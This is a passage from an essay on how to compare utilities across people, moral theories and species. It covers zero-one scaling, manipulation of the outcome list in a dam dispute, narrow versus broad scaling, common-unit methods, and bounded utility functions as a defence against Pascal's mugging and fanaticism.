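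That division seems fairer, but the rule reaches it by treating the disability as if it made no difference. The disabled person still has half the other's utility, and someone might want to give him more than 50 because of that. The scaled numbers provide no basis for doing so, because the two people are equally well off on that scale.

Zero-one scaling also seems to favor people who want little. Suppose two sisters live in identical flats. One has never wanted anything much better and rates her flat 0.9, while the other dreams of a house by the sea and rates hers 0.5. By this rule, the first sister is better off, and the second could apparently improve her life just by giving up her dream.

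Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, gives a starker example. Two people each have the life they would choose over any other, but one is depressed and the other is happy. Zero-one scaling counts them as equally well off. A defender might reply that nobody could be depressed in the life they would most want. Sevilla answers that this is a claim about how choices relate to feelings, and that people who adopt zero-one scaling because feelings are unobservable aren't entitled to make it. They have to say that the depression wouldn't matter even if it occurred.

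To separate what matters from what we can observe, Sevilla supposes that we could read minds. On the zero-one view, this would not help us compare people's welfare once we knew what they would choose. Even someone who chose an antidepressant and recovered from a deep sadness would be better off because they got what they chose, not because the sadness had gone. This is hard to believe, which suggests that the rule leaves out something important about welfare.

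Hausman and the four critics agree that zero-one utilities are a bad measure of welfare, and disagree only about why. Hausman answers that each critic's example counts against the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. The critics judge welfare by something else, such as suffering, so they find it absurd that two people at the top of their own preference rankings must be equally well off.

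Supporters of the theory can reply in two ways. One is to count only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. Very extravagant or very modest wants might fail this test, in which case the rule wouldn't always favour people who learn to want less. Hausman grants that this partly answers the objections but still finds the rule ethically implausible. This reply doesn't help with Sen's example, since the disabled person's preferences need not be irrational.

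The other is an economist's reply that preference satisfaction is only evidence of welfare. Hausman thinks that preference satisfaction is too hard to measure to be good evidence, and that economists who make this reply need to explain what welfare is. They also give up Hausman's argument for equal limits, because that argument requires welfare to be preference satisfaction.

### A bacterium's range and a human's

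Capacities differ much more between species than within one. Grilo rejects zero-one scaling because it implies that taking one bacterium from its worst state to its best is as good as doing the same for one human. A course of antibiotics that kills billions of bacteria to cure one patient would then be a catastrophe.

Bacteria may have no preferences of the kind that matter morally, but mice and hens do seem to want things, so the problem remains for them. In the discussion of Grilo's post, one defender of the rule accepted that the rule, combined with strict preference utilitarianism, probably gives animals the same weight as humans. The defender couldn't see how else to compare them, and suspected that the fault lay with utilitarianism.

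Equal limits also make it all-or-nothing whether a being counts, since each being gets either a full range or none. One commenter on *Destroying the Utility Monster* suggested thinking back through our ancestors one at a time. Eventually we reach a fish, which we wouldn't care about as we do about a person, but our concern fades gradually along the way and doesn't suddenly stop at any generation. Equal limits would require a generation whose members count for nothing while their children count as much as we do.

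Grilo concludes more from this kind of gradual change, arguing that everything has at least a little moral value. A critic compared the argument to the paradox of the heap, in which one grain of sand isn't a heap and adding a grain never seems to make it one, so even a million grains aren't a heap. This is a good reason to doubt that everything has moral value. But the objection to equal limits needs only the weaker premise that a tiny difference between two animals shouldn't take their weight from nothing to the maximum. That premise doesn't lead to the paradox, because many tiny changes in weight can add up to a large one.

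If ranges differ between species, we need to know by how much. Grilo suggests that a being's moral weight might be roughly proportional to its number of neurons, or more plausibly to that number raised to some power:

weight = Nᵃ

Humans have about 86 billion neurons, and the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302. If a being's range of utility is proportional to its number of neurons raised to the power a, a human's range is about 285 million times the worm's when a is 1, about 17,000 times when a is a half, and the same when a is 0. Setting equal limits therefore means assuming that the number of neurons makes no difference once a being counts at all.

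Nobody knows the right exponent, or whether neurons are the right thing to count. We can't avoid the question by rounding small weights down to zero. Grilo points out that soil animals have far fewer neurons each than humans but more in total, so even a very small weight for each could affect a decision.

### When one moral theory has more at stake

Philosophers have had a similar argument about moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart proposed a "principle of equity among moral theories" for people who are unsure which theory is right. In any decision, the principle treats every theory's best available option as equally right and every theory's worst as equally wrong. If a theory ranks all the options equally, they all count as maximally right according to that theory. Lockhart compared the principle to democracy, in which each qualified voter has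 one vote however strongly they feel.

Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. Suppose Nadia is choosing between chicken and bean stew. She is 60% confident in a form of utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, and 40% confident in one that also counts the welfare of chickens. Both theories count the 1 extra unit of pleasure she would get from eating the chicken instead of the stew, but only the second counts the 4 units of suffering caused by producing the chicken.

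| | Only humans count (60%) | Chickens count too (40%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, original units | 1 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Stew, original units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken, equal limits | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stew, equal limits | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the original units, Nadia should have the stew. Under Lockhart's principle, she should have the chicken, even if producing it caused 4 million units of suffering. When there are only two options and neither theory is indifferent, the principle always favours the more probable theory.

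This objection is strong because the two theories share a unit. They agree about how much Nadia's pleasure matters, and the second just adds something the first leaves out. Applying Lockhart's principle discards that information. In the later *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), Sepielli also called the principle arbitrary and found serious flaws in a version that compares theories over all conceivable situations.

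But some theories don't seem to share a unit. Prioritarians think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose we measure how well off people are by how long they live, and a prioritarian values a life of x years at √x. Like a utilitarian, the prioritarian thinks saving two people in the same position is twice as good as saving one. We might therefore try to use the value of saving one person as a common unit.

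Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years of life. For a 16-year-old, the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. For a 64-year-old, the utilitarian gain is also 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5 utilitarian units. No single exchange rate makes the two gains equal for both patients. It is unclear what would make it true that one theory has more at stake than the other. If nothing would, Sepielli's objection has much less force.

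### What people may mean by equal limits

People who set everyone's limits equal may believe that one person's best and worst outcomes are as good and as bad as another's, that fairness requires us to treat them that way whether or not they are, or that there is no fact about whose range is wider, so we need a convention.

Most of the examples in this section count against the claim that the extremes really are equal. The claim is hard to believe of Sen's two people, of the depressed person and the happy one, or of a worm and a human. Hausman's argument doesn't establish it, since he shows at most that two people at the top of their rankings have their preferences equally satisfied. Someone could still defend the claim as a rough approximation for people in similar circumstances, but that would not make it a general rule.

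The same examples do little to weaken the fairness claim. Karni and Weymark present equal limits as an ethical assumption. They treat people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", so finding someone with an unusually wide range wouldn't refute them. An objector would have to show that ignoring the difference is unfair.

Sen's example is difficult partly because it supports both sides. Ignoring capacity means the disabled person does not lose income for enjoying it less, which seems fair. But it also removes the grounds for giving him extra help. Fairness therefore seems a better reason for not holding a low capacity against someone than for ignoring it altogether.

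Fairness is also a weaker argument outside the human case. Equal votes make sense among citizens who have equal standing, but a hen may not have the same standing, and we can't be unfair to a moral theory. The utilitarian who accepts the monster's claim rejects the fairness argument altogether, and would ask why a fair procedure is worth losing 990 units of pleasure. Better measurement wouldn't settle that dispute, because both sides could already agree on exactly how much the monster enjoys its cookies.

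Those who favour a convention can cite the economist Lionel Robbins, whom Hammond quotes at the start of a chapter on interpersonal comparisons. Robbins said that his own comparisons felt more like judgments of value than of fact. If there is no fact about how the strengths of different people's preferences compare, equal limits can't misrepresent it. But a convention shouldn't override a common unit where we have one, as in Nadia's case. And the absence of a fact is no reason to prefer equal ranges to equal variances or any other convention.

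Jevons's thousandfold difference calls for different treatment, because in that case there is a fact we can't discover, so we have to estimate it. Equal ranges are a reasonable estimate for two people when we know nothing that distinguishes them, but a poor one for a human and a worm, whose nervous systems give us plenty of reason to expect a difference.

Often a rough estimate is enough. Sen suggested in 1970 that we could work with a range of possible exchange rates and accept the conclusions that hold at every rate in it. Ann and Ben's compromise, Y, was the best option at many exchange rates, so they could choose it without agreeing that their ranges were equal. Rosa's case against Tom is stronger. Even if his range were a hundred times as wide as hers, his longer drive would count for only 0.01 on her scale, compared with 0.2 for the loss of her house.

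## Agreeing on the outcomes that fix the scale

The result of Rosa and Tom's dispute depended on whether the scale covered only the two routes or everything that could happen to them. Any rule that sets the same limits for everyone's utilities has this problem. Even if two groups agree that utilities should run from 0 to 1, they must also agree which outcomes get 0 and which get 1.

### A catastrophe nobody proposes

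Suppose the farmers upstream and the town downstream are choosing between a high dam (X), a low dam (Y) and no dam (W) on a river. The farmers' utilities are 10, 6 and 0, and the town's are 4, 9 and 0. If each group counts once, zero-one scaling picks the low dam.

Then someone adds a fourth outcome to the list, a dam that bursts and floods the town (Z), though nobody proposes building such a dam. The farmers would be no worse off under Z than with no dam, so they give it 0, while the town gives it −36.

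| | High dam (X) | Low dam (Y) | No dam (W) | Burst dam (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' utility | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Town's utility | 4 | 9 | 0 | −36 |
| Zero-one total without Z | 1.44 | 1.60 | 0 | |
| Zero-one total with Z | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0 |

Adding the flood to the list makes the high dam win, even though nobody's underlying preferences have changed. On the short list, the town preferred the low dam by 0.56, which outweighed the farmers' preference of 0.4 for the high one. The flood is so bad for the town that including it stretches the town's range from 9 units to 45. The town's scaled preference therefore shrinks to 0.11, while the farmers' stays at 0.4.

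Any added outcome that the town rates below −3.5 or above 12.5 has the same effect as the disaster, as long as the farmers' range stays the same. The town can retaliate by adding a drought worth −30 to the farmers and 0 to itself. The farmers' range then grows to 40, and the low dam wins again, by 1.90 to 1.89. Each side therefore has a reason to add outcomes that the other rates very low or very high, and it can do so without lying about its own preferences.

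Karni and Weymark measure preference strength in percentage points of the chance of getting one's best outcome instead of one's worst. When the town's worst outcome is having no dam, getting the low dam instead of the high one is worth 56 points. When the worst outcome is a flood, each point is worth five times as much to the town, so the same change is worth only 11. Karni and Weymark's theorem takes the list of outcomes as given, and zero-one scaling satisfies their impartiality axiom on both lists.

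The groups can't avoid the problem by considering only the two dams, because comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires other outcomes, and the groups have to decide which ones. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's independence condition because such comparisons need other outcomes.

Adding a redundant outcome would be harmless under the axioms of Börgers and Choo, but the flood isn't redundant, because no gamble over the other outcomes is as bad for the town. Their theorem also requires more than six outcomes for every person. They think this is reasonable, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States. But two groups choosing among three dams can't use the theorem without adding many outcomes that nobody has proposed.

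### An odd number of stars

An outcome can distort the scale even if nobody can bring it about. In an online discussion of scaled utilities, one commenter imagined two people with the same preferences, except that one also strongly wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars.

Suppose that everything in ordinary life ranges from 0 to 10 in utility for two people, Mia and Jon, and that Mia gains another 90 if the number of stars is odd. Her utilities then run from 0 to 100 and Jon's from 0 to 10. When both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, an ice cream that adds 1 to the original utility of whoever eats it counts for 0.01 if Mia gets it and 0.1 if Jon does. Jon therefore has ten times Mia's influence over ice cream, housing and medical care, so a rule meant to restrain utility monsters has made him one. Yet Mia and Jon would make the same decisions in every situation they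 will ever face, because neither can affect the number of stars.

A defender of the rule accepted this result, arguing that if Mia wants an odd number of stars more than anything else, ice cream must matter little to her, so it may as well go to Jon. It does matter little to her compared with the stars. But we wanted to know whether it matters less to Mia than to Jon, and they would give up the same amount of sleep or money for it.

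The defender also suggested that Mia should stop wanting something unattainable. Mia could reply that changing her preferences wouldn't get her what she wants now. But she would benefit from not mentioning the stars, since mentioning them reduces her influence by nine tenths.

The commenter who thought of the example found it odd to set the scale by extreme outcomes, which hardly ever occur, and suggested using a basket of familiar outcomes instead. This would help Mia, but people would still have to agree on which outcomes to include.

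### Three possible lists

The simplest list contains only the options under discussion. Lockhart's principle uses this list for moral theories, and in the dam dispute it excludes the flood. But the result then depends on which options happen to be proposed. If the groups drop the option of having no dam, which both like least, each gives 1 to its preferred dam and 0 to the other, and the low dam, which won before, now only ties.

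A list of everything conceivable can't change in this way, because it already includes every outcome that anyone might add. Sepielli considered a list like this for moral theories. But it includes the stars, and many people and theories have no best or worst conceivable outcome. If their utilities are unbounded, there is no range to scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that on many moral views, an option's value depends on what else is available. Giving ten dollars to charity might be generous if it is all you can afford and stingy if you could easily give a thousand. The list would therefore have to include each option once for each set of alternatives.

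Some economists try to agree only on the bottom of the scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* quotes a 1979 article by Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, who assume that some outcome is among the worst for everyone, such as "all the members of the society die". That gives everyone the same zero, but if we then scale each person's utilities from that zero to their best outcome, the people who dread the shared outcome most have the least influence on choices among the other outcomes.

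Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a list of everything the chooser might face. It excludes the stars, since no decision affects them, and includes the flood only to the extent that the flood might really be an option. Following Sen, they call a method narrow if it scales each decision separately and broad if it sets one scale for all decisions.

### Going round in circles

Narrow scaling can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose ten residents are deciding whether to build a library, a park or a pool. Their utilities have the same pattern as those in Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's proof, which is about three moral theories with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%.

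| | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four residents | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three residents | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three other residents | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If only two of the projects are available, narrow scaling gives each resident's preferred project 1 and the other 0. The size of the original gap no longer matters, so the rule just counts how many residents prefer each project. The park beats the library by 7 to 3, the pool beats the park by 7 to 3, and the library beats the pool by 6 to 4. If the residents had planned a library, they would switch to the park, then to the pool, and then back to the library, perhaps paying an architect each time.

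The same thing happens if they equalise variances or totals above the worst option. With only two options, the result of any method that scales each decision separately depends only on which one each person prefers. Using a single scale for all three projects avoids the cycle. The totals are then 4.5 for the library, 5 for the park and 5.5 for the pool, and the pool beats either of the others whether or not the third is available.

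Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord say that the cycles aren't necessarily a decisive objection. They think it matters more that narrow scaling ignores differences in stakes between decisions. For instance, whether to lie might matter a great deal to a follower of Kant and very little to a utilitarian.

Ignoring stakes can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three neighbours vote on three projects. Two of them gain 1 from each project and the third loses 3, and each neighbour is the loser once. With narrow scaling, every project passes by 2 to 1. After all three are built, each neighbour has gained 2 and lost 3, so all of them would have preferred to build nothing. If we set one scale for all the projects together, everyone's range runs from −3 to 2, and each project adds 0.2 for two neighbours and subtracts 0.6 for the third, so all three projects fail. I think this is a stronger argument against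 narrow scaling than the cycles, because people can see the problem even if they don't care about consistency.

Broad scaling is much harder to use. To apply it to the dams, we need to know how the gap between them compares with all the other gaps the farmers and the town might ever face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that we will often have very little idea. They reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not what rules people should try to follow in practice. That is a fair reply for a theory of moral uncertainty, but it doesn't help two groups who need to agree on a dam, because neither group can work out the number they would need to settle their dispute.

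### Whose probabilities set the weights

Even if the groups knew every option they might face, they would still have to decide how much each one counts. The measure over options sets these weights, which now have to reflect how likely each option is to come up, as well as correct for options that someone has split into several.

For range scaling, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would divide each person's utilities by their expected range. This is the average of the person's ranges over all the decisions they might face, weighted by how likely each decision is. Suppose the farmers and the town might face only two decisions, one with the flood among the options and one without. If the decision with the flood has probability q, the town's expected range is

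9(1 − q) + 45q = 9 + 36q

while the farmers' is always 10. The low dam wins if 5/(9 + 36q) is greater than 0.4, which means that q must be below about 9.7%.

Variance scaling is even more sensitive. If the other three outcomes share the remaining weight equally, a weight of about 0.8% on the flood is enough for the high dam to win. So the groups could agree completely about their preferences and the method, and still fight over whether the flood's weight should be 0.5% or 1%.

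Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose taking the number from the chooser's fundamental prior, the probabilities that the person starts with before taking any evidence into account, because these never change. The chooser's current beliefs about which options will come up change as the person learns more and makes decisions, so using them would make the exchange rate change too. Someone might then have to choose an option knowing that, once they had chosen it, the new weights would make them wish they had chosen differently. On one view of probability, a person's prior is a psychological fact about them, and on another, there are also facts about what it should be. On either view, it is hard to see how anyone could find out what their prior is.

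The proposal works best for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right, because that person has only one prior. The farmers and the town have at least two between them. Suppose the town puts q at 20% and the farmers put it at 2%. The high dam wins if the town's estimate is used, and the low dam wins if the farmers' estimate is used, so each group would do better with its opponent's estimate than with its own. The people who fear a flood may well consider it most likely, and they would then lose the dam they want by reporting their estimate honestly.

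Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord respond that different priors cause trouble for any attempt to combine people's preferences, a point they take from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose Ann and Ben consider a bet that moves one unit of utility from Ben to Ann if it rains tomorrow and from Ann to Ben if it doesn't. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80% and Ben thinks it is 20%, so both want the bet. But their total utility is the same whatever the weather, so a planner who goes by the total has no reason to prefer the bet. To avoid such conflicts, we have to evaluate everything with one set of probabilities. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord conclude that needing a single set for variance scaling creates no additional problem.

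I don't think this is quite right. Disagreement about probabilities matters in the bet because the outcome is uncertain. In the dam dispute, both groups know exactly what they would get from either dam, and adding up their utilities would normally require no probabilities. The prior now affects the choice because it sets the exchange rate. The groups therefore have to resolve their disagreement about what might happen elsewhere, which they could otherwise have ignored, before they can compare two certain outcomes.

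### Leaving out what everyone would reject

In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, the economists Yannai Gonczarowski and Ella Segev instead set the scale using only undominated options. An option is dominated if some other option, or some gamble over the options, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The burst dam is dominated because the town prefers having no dam and the farmers don't mind either way. Having no dam is also dominated because both groups prefer either of the working dams.

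Each person's best undominated option gets 1 and their worst undominated option gets 0. A dominated option can score below 0, but it doesn't affect the scale. This answers Kenneth Arrow's 1951 objection to ordinary zero-one scaling. According to Gonczarowski and Segev, Arrow called such scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding an option that everyone would reject can change society's choice among the rest.

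They support their rule with six axioms, including familiar ones such as treating people alike and respecting unanimity. The important one here is a version of independence, which requires that removing an option not change the differences between the social scores of the remaining options, as long as each person's best option and worst undominated option remain as good as before. Together, the six axioms determine a single measure of how far any option falls short of the best one, apart from the choice of unit. But if we replace "worst undominated option" with "worst option" in the independence axiom, a similar proof leads back to ordinary zero-one scaling. The farmers and the town therefore can't use the axioms to decide between the lists, because one of the axioms already assumes a choice of list.

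The new scale converts the farmers' old utilities of 6 to 10, and the town's of 4 to 9, to a range of 0 to 1. The high dam scores 1 for the farmers and 0 for the town, and the scores for the low dam are reversed. The dams tie whether or not the list includes the flood, which nobody proposed, so including it no longer makes the town lose.

The tie also shows that when only two options are undominated, the rule just counts how many people prefer each one, so two commuters can again outvote Rosa over her house. We can't fix this by comparing the loss of a house with something much worse for everybody, because the rule ignores dominated outcomes. It ignores them even though outcomes that may be useless as proposals can still tell us a lot about how much people care.

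People can still manipulate the list, though it takes more effort. Suppose the farmers propose a gigantic dam that would submerge the town, worth 11 to them and −36 to the town. Because it is the farmers' favourite, it is undominated, so it stretches the town's scale just as the flood did. The high dam now totals 1.69, compared with 1 each for the low dam and the gigantic one. The farmers get the high dam by proposing one they like only slightly better. Gonczarowski and Segev acknowledge that adding options can change an option's score.

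The groups would therefore have to negotiate what counts as a genuine option. That seems much easier than agreeing on everything conceivable, since they could rule out proposals that are illegal or impossible to finance. Real negotiators are also used to this question. Gonczarowski and Segev compare their undominated options to the "zone of possible agreement" in negotiation textbooks.

The rule can also be practical when there are very many options. Suppose a college has to assign 20 rooms to 20 students. There are more than two quintillion ways to do it, but setting the scale requires only the best and worst room each student gets in any undominated assignment. Gonczarowski and Segev give an algorithm that finds these rooms quickly. They also use their measure to evaluate the common practice of letting students choose in random order, and find that no other method that uses only the students'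 rankings can reduce its worst-case loss by more than about 28%.

### Measuring in a shared unit

Caradonna and Raines use a change that everyone welcomes as a common unit, rather than starting with anyone's best and worst outcomes. The commenter on Mia's stars suggested doing this with familiar outcomes. For gambles, the change can be a shift in probability from one outcome to another. We then rescale each group's utilities so that the same shift is worth the same to both groups.

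Both the farmers and the town would welcome a shift in probability from no dam to the high dam. A complete shift is worth 10 to the farmers and 4 to the town, so we divide the farmers' utilities by 10 and the town's by 4. The high dam totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the low dam 0.6 + 2.25 = 2.85, so the low dam ranks first. If we use a shift from no dam to the low dam instead, we divide the farmers' utilities by 6 and the town's by 9. The high dam totals 1.67 + 0.44 = 2.11 and the low dam 1 + 1 = 2, so the high dam now ranks first.

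Each group does better when the unit is something it values little, because its other gains then amount to more units. The farmers, who want a high dam, should therefore argue for measuring everything in low dams, and the town, which wants a low dam, should argue for measuring everything in high dams.

Caradonna and Raines also allow a unit defined by lowering the chance of the worst outcome and multiplying the chances of all the others by the same factor. Adding up utilities measured this way ranks options in the same order as the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies together each group's gain over the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is no dam, the low dam ranks higher, with a product of 6 × 9 = 54 against 10 × 4 = 40 for the high dam. If the worst outcome is the flood, the high dam ranks higher, with 10 × 40 = 400 against 6 × 45 = 270.

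| What sets the scale | Winner without the flood | Winner with the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's best and worst outcomes | Low dam | High dam |
| Best and worst undominated options | Tie | Tie |
| Shift from no dam to the high dam | Low dam | Low dam |
| Shift from no dam to the low dam | High dam | High dam |
| Gains over the worst outcome, multiplied | Low dam | High dam |

For a group with sufficiently varied preferences over gambles, Caradonna and Raines prove that these two kinds of unit, and mixtures of them, are the only ones. This leaves people less to negotiate. For example, nobody could insist on squaring everyone's zero-one utilities before adding them, because the results wouldn't share a unit. Zero-one scaling itself is allowed. In their example, the outcomes are sums of money and everyone agrees that the largest is best and the smallest is worst, so using a shift from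 the smallest to the largest as the unit gives everyone the same range. But people would still have to agree on which sums to include.

Some disputes have no common unit. The owner of landfill site A and the neighbour, for example, have exactly opposite preferences over the possible sites, so any shift that one welcomes is bad for the other. They would have to bring in something else they both want, such as money, and agree to measure everything in it. Caradonna and Raines can tell them whether a proposed unit is consistent with their preferences, but not whether using it is fair when one of them is much richer.

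The choice of measure can change which good a government should tax. Suppose three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of them, respectively, on the first of two goods. The government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. One valid unit for measuring the households' losses is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. In this unit, the losses total 0.65 if the government taxes the first good and 0.88 if it taxes the second, so it should tax the first. Economists often use money instead, asking how much each household would need at some fixed set of prices to be as well off as it is. At the example's prices, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, which favours taxing the second good.

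Caradonna and Raines reject the money totals because the three households' figures have no common unit in their sense. The totals also count a 1% cut in the richest household's consumption two and a half to three times as heavily as a 1% cut for either of the others. Caradonna and Raines's own unit counts the three cuts equally. But someone who thinks a 1% cut matters more to a poor household than to a rich one would reject both measures, and the existence of a common unit is no argument against that view. Caradonna and Raines say they aren't measuring how much satisfaction anyone feels.

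Under any common unit, two people with the same preferences get the same numbers, apart from a constant, even if one of them feels everything a thousand times as intensely as the other. This protects people from a utility monster who shares their preferences, but not from one with unusual preferences. If Mia and Jon measure everything in ice creams, each of them gets 1 for an ice cream, and Jon no longer has ten times Mia's influence over ordinary things. But an odd number of stars is now worth 90 ice creams to Mia, nine times the difference between the best and worst outcomes Jon could have in ordinary life. If anyone found a way to change the number of stars, her preference would outweigh everything he cares about.

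## Tiny chances of vast gains

A preference as strong as Mia's for an odd number of stars can also dominate the decisions of someone acting alone whenever a gamble offers even a tiny chance of satisfying it. The usual remedy is a bounded utility function.

### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 units of utility if heads comes up on the first toss, 4 if it first comes up on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chances of these results are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each adds 1 to the expected utility:

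(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit. Someone who maximises expected utility should therefore give up any finite amount of utility to play, although three players in four win 4 units or less.

The original game paid out money, and extra money matters less to a player the richer they are. The mathematician Karl Menger noticed in 1934 that this doesn't solve the problem. If utility has no upper limit, we can always find prizes worth 2, 4, 8 units of utility and so on, whatever the prizes consist of.

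Pascal's mugging involves only one gamble. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it as a dialogue in 2009, and Hiller and Hasan (2023) retell it in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with more. When Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000, the mugger offers 2,000 times the amount. Pascal becomes more sceptical, so the mugger claims magic powers and raises the offer again. Whatever probability Pascal names, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the better bet.

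In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of the dialogue, Pascal replies that bigger promises are less believable, and he proposes a probability that falls as the number of promised days of bliss rises. The mugger then says that a crowd of colleagues is silently making the same promise, which makes the expected utility unlimited again. Pascal can choose a probability that falls faster, but his only reason for choosing it would be that it lets him keep his wallet.

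Hiller and Hasan answer that many other beings might reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet, so the tiny chances cancel out. This answer needs no bound on utility. But the chances have to match almost exactly, because even a slight difference becomes enormous when multiplied by a vast reward.

A bound stops the mugger without this balancing. If Pascal's utilities run from 0 to 1 and he believes a promise with probability p, the promise can add at most p to his expected utility. Once p is lower than the utility of keeping the wallet, no promised reward is large enough to make him hand it over.

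Another argument for bounds comes from the philosopher Vann McGee. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post in favour of bounded functions, outlines his proof that someone with an unbounded function can accept a series of attractive bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, suppose we again toss a coin until it lands heads, and offer these bets:

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
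| First | 1 if heads first comes on toss 1 | 3 if it first comes on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| Second | 4 if it first comes on toss 2 | 9 if it first comes on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| Third | 10 if it first comes on toss 3 | 21 if it first comes on toss 4 | 1/16 |

If the bets continue in this way forever, each one is worth taking, but anyone who takes them all loses exactly 1 unit overall. For instance, if heads first comes up on toss 3, they win 9 on the second bet and lose 10 on the third.

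Nobody can place infinitely many bets. A commenter on the post also doubted that the argument supports a bound at all. We can make the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − … add up to plus or minus infinity by pairing the terms differently. Mathematicians conclude that the series has no sum, not that there is a largest whole number.

Some well-established versions of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms imply a bound, and Kosonen (2025) notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that standard sets of axioms typically require one. Roughly, such axioms cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes and give each one a finite expected utility, which the St Petersburg game wouldn't have if utility were unbounded. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require a bound if we apply them only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and someone who rejects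 the bound can also reject the axioms for infinite gambles.

### A ceiling on the value of lives

Suppose someone's utility for a world in which n happy people ever live is

u(n) = n / (n + K)

with K equal to ten billion. Ten billion lives have a utility of 0.5, a hundred billion have about 0.91, and no number of lives reaches 1. If the St Petersburg game pays out 2, 4, 8 lives and so on, and n starts at 0, the game is now worth only about as much as 33 lives for certain.

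Starting from n = 0, one certain life has a utility of 1/(K + 1), and no number of lives has a utility above 1. Trading the certain life for a chance p of more lives is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 1/(K + 1), or about 1 in 10 billion, however many lives are offered.

The protection depends on K. If K were 10¹⁰⁰, the threshold would be about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and Kosonen points out that a very high limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. If K were 1,000, saving a million lives would be only about 1% better than saving 100,000. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a low limit looks like insensitivity to scale and that a very high one is no different in practice from having none.

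Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem arises for more than one utility function. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 swaps the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

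If each ticket is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness), the view that for any certain gain and any probability above zero, some gain is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better. Anyone who rejects fanaticism and keeps transitivity must at some point refuse to swap one ticket for the next. In refusing, they hold that no increase in the payoff makes up for the slight fall in probability, a view Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

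A bounded function is timid. If the devil offers happy lives instead of years, someone who uses u will accept thirteen swaps and have a 98.7% chance of ten trillion lives. They will refuse the fourteenth, however many lives the devil offers, because ten trillion lives already have a utility of 0.999001, and a 99.9% chance of a utility below 1 is worth less than 0.999.

### What happens near the ceiling

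Refusing the fourteenth swap seems reasonable, but the same function leads to stranger refusals. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could improve it so that 99 out of 100 wins save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, 99 out of 100 wins save 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and the other saves none.

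Someone who uses u and starts from n = 0 stops after 19 changes. They won't turn 10²² lives saved into 10²³ in 99 out of 100 wins if it means saving one person fewer in the remaining one. This is hard to accept, because the vast gain is also far more likely than the tiny loss.

Someone with a bounded utility function can also be extremely averse to risk. Suppose a fair coin gives them 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gamble on the same coin gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds a second to the misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

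Even u, the bounded function that protected Pascal from the mugger, can give great weight to long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians record a long and happy past but can't completely rule out that an earlier generation faked the records. Suppose the records show 100 trillion happy lives, and there is one chance in a million that they are fake and nobody has lived well before now. Under u, one extra life is worth about a hundred million times as much if the records are fake. A plan that saves one person only if they are fake is therefore about as good as a plan that saves a hundred people only if they are genuine, so the utopians would base their policy on a very unlikely conspiracy.

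### The Egyptology objection

The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit objected to the view that we should maximise average well-being because it implies that whether having a child makes the world better can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) raises a similar objection against people who reject tiny chances of vast gains.

With u, we can calculate the effect. If N happy people have already lived, one more life adds

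K / ((N + K)(N + K + 1))

while unlimited lives add K/(N + K). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability above which someone should give up the certain life:

1 / (N + K + 1)

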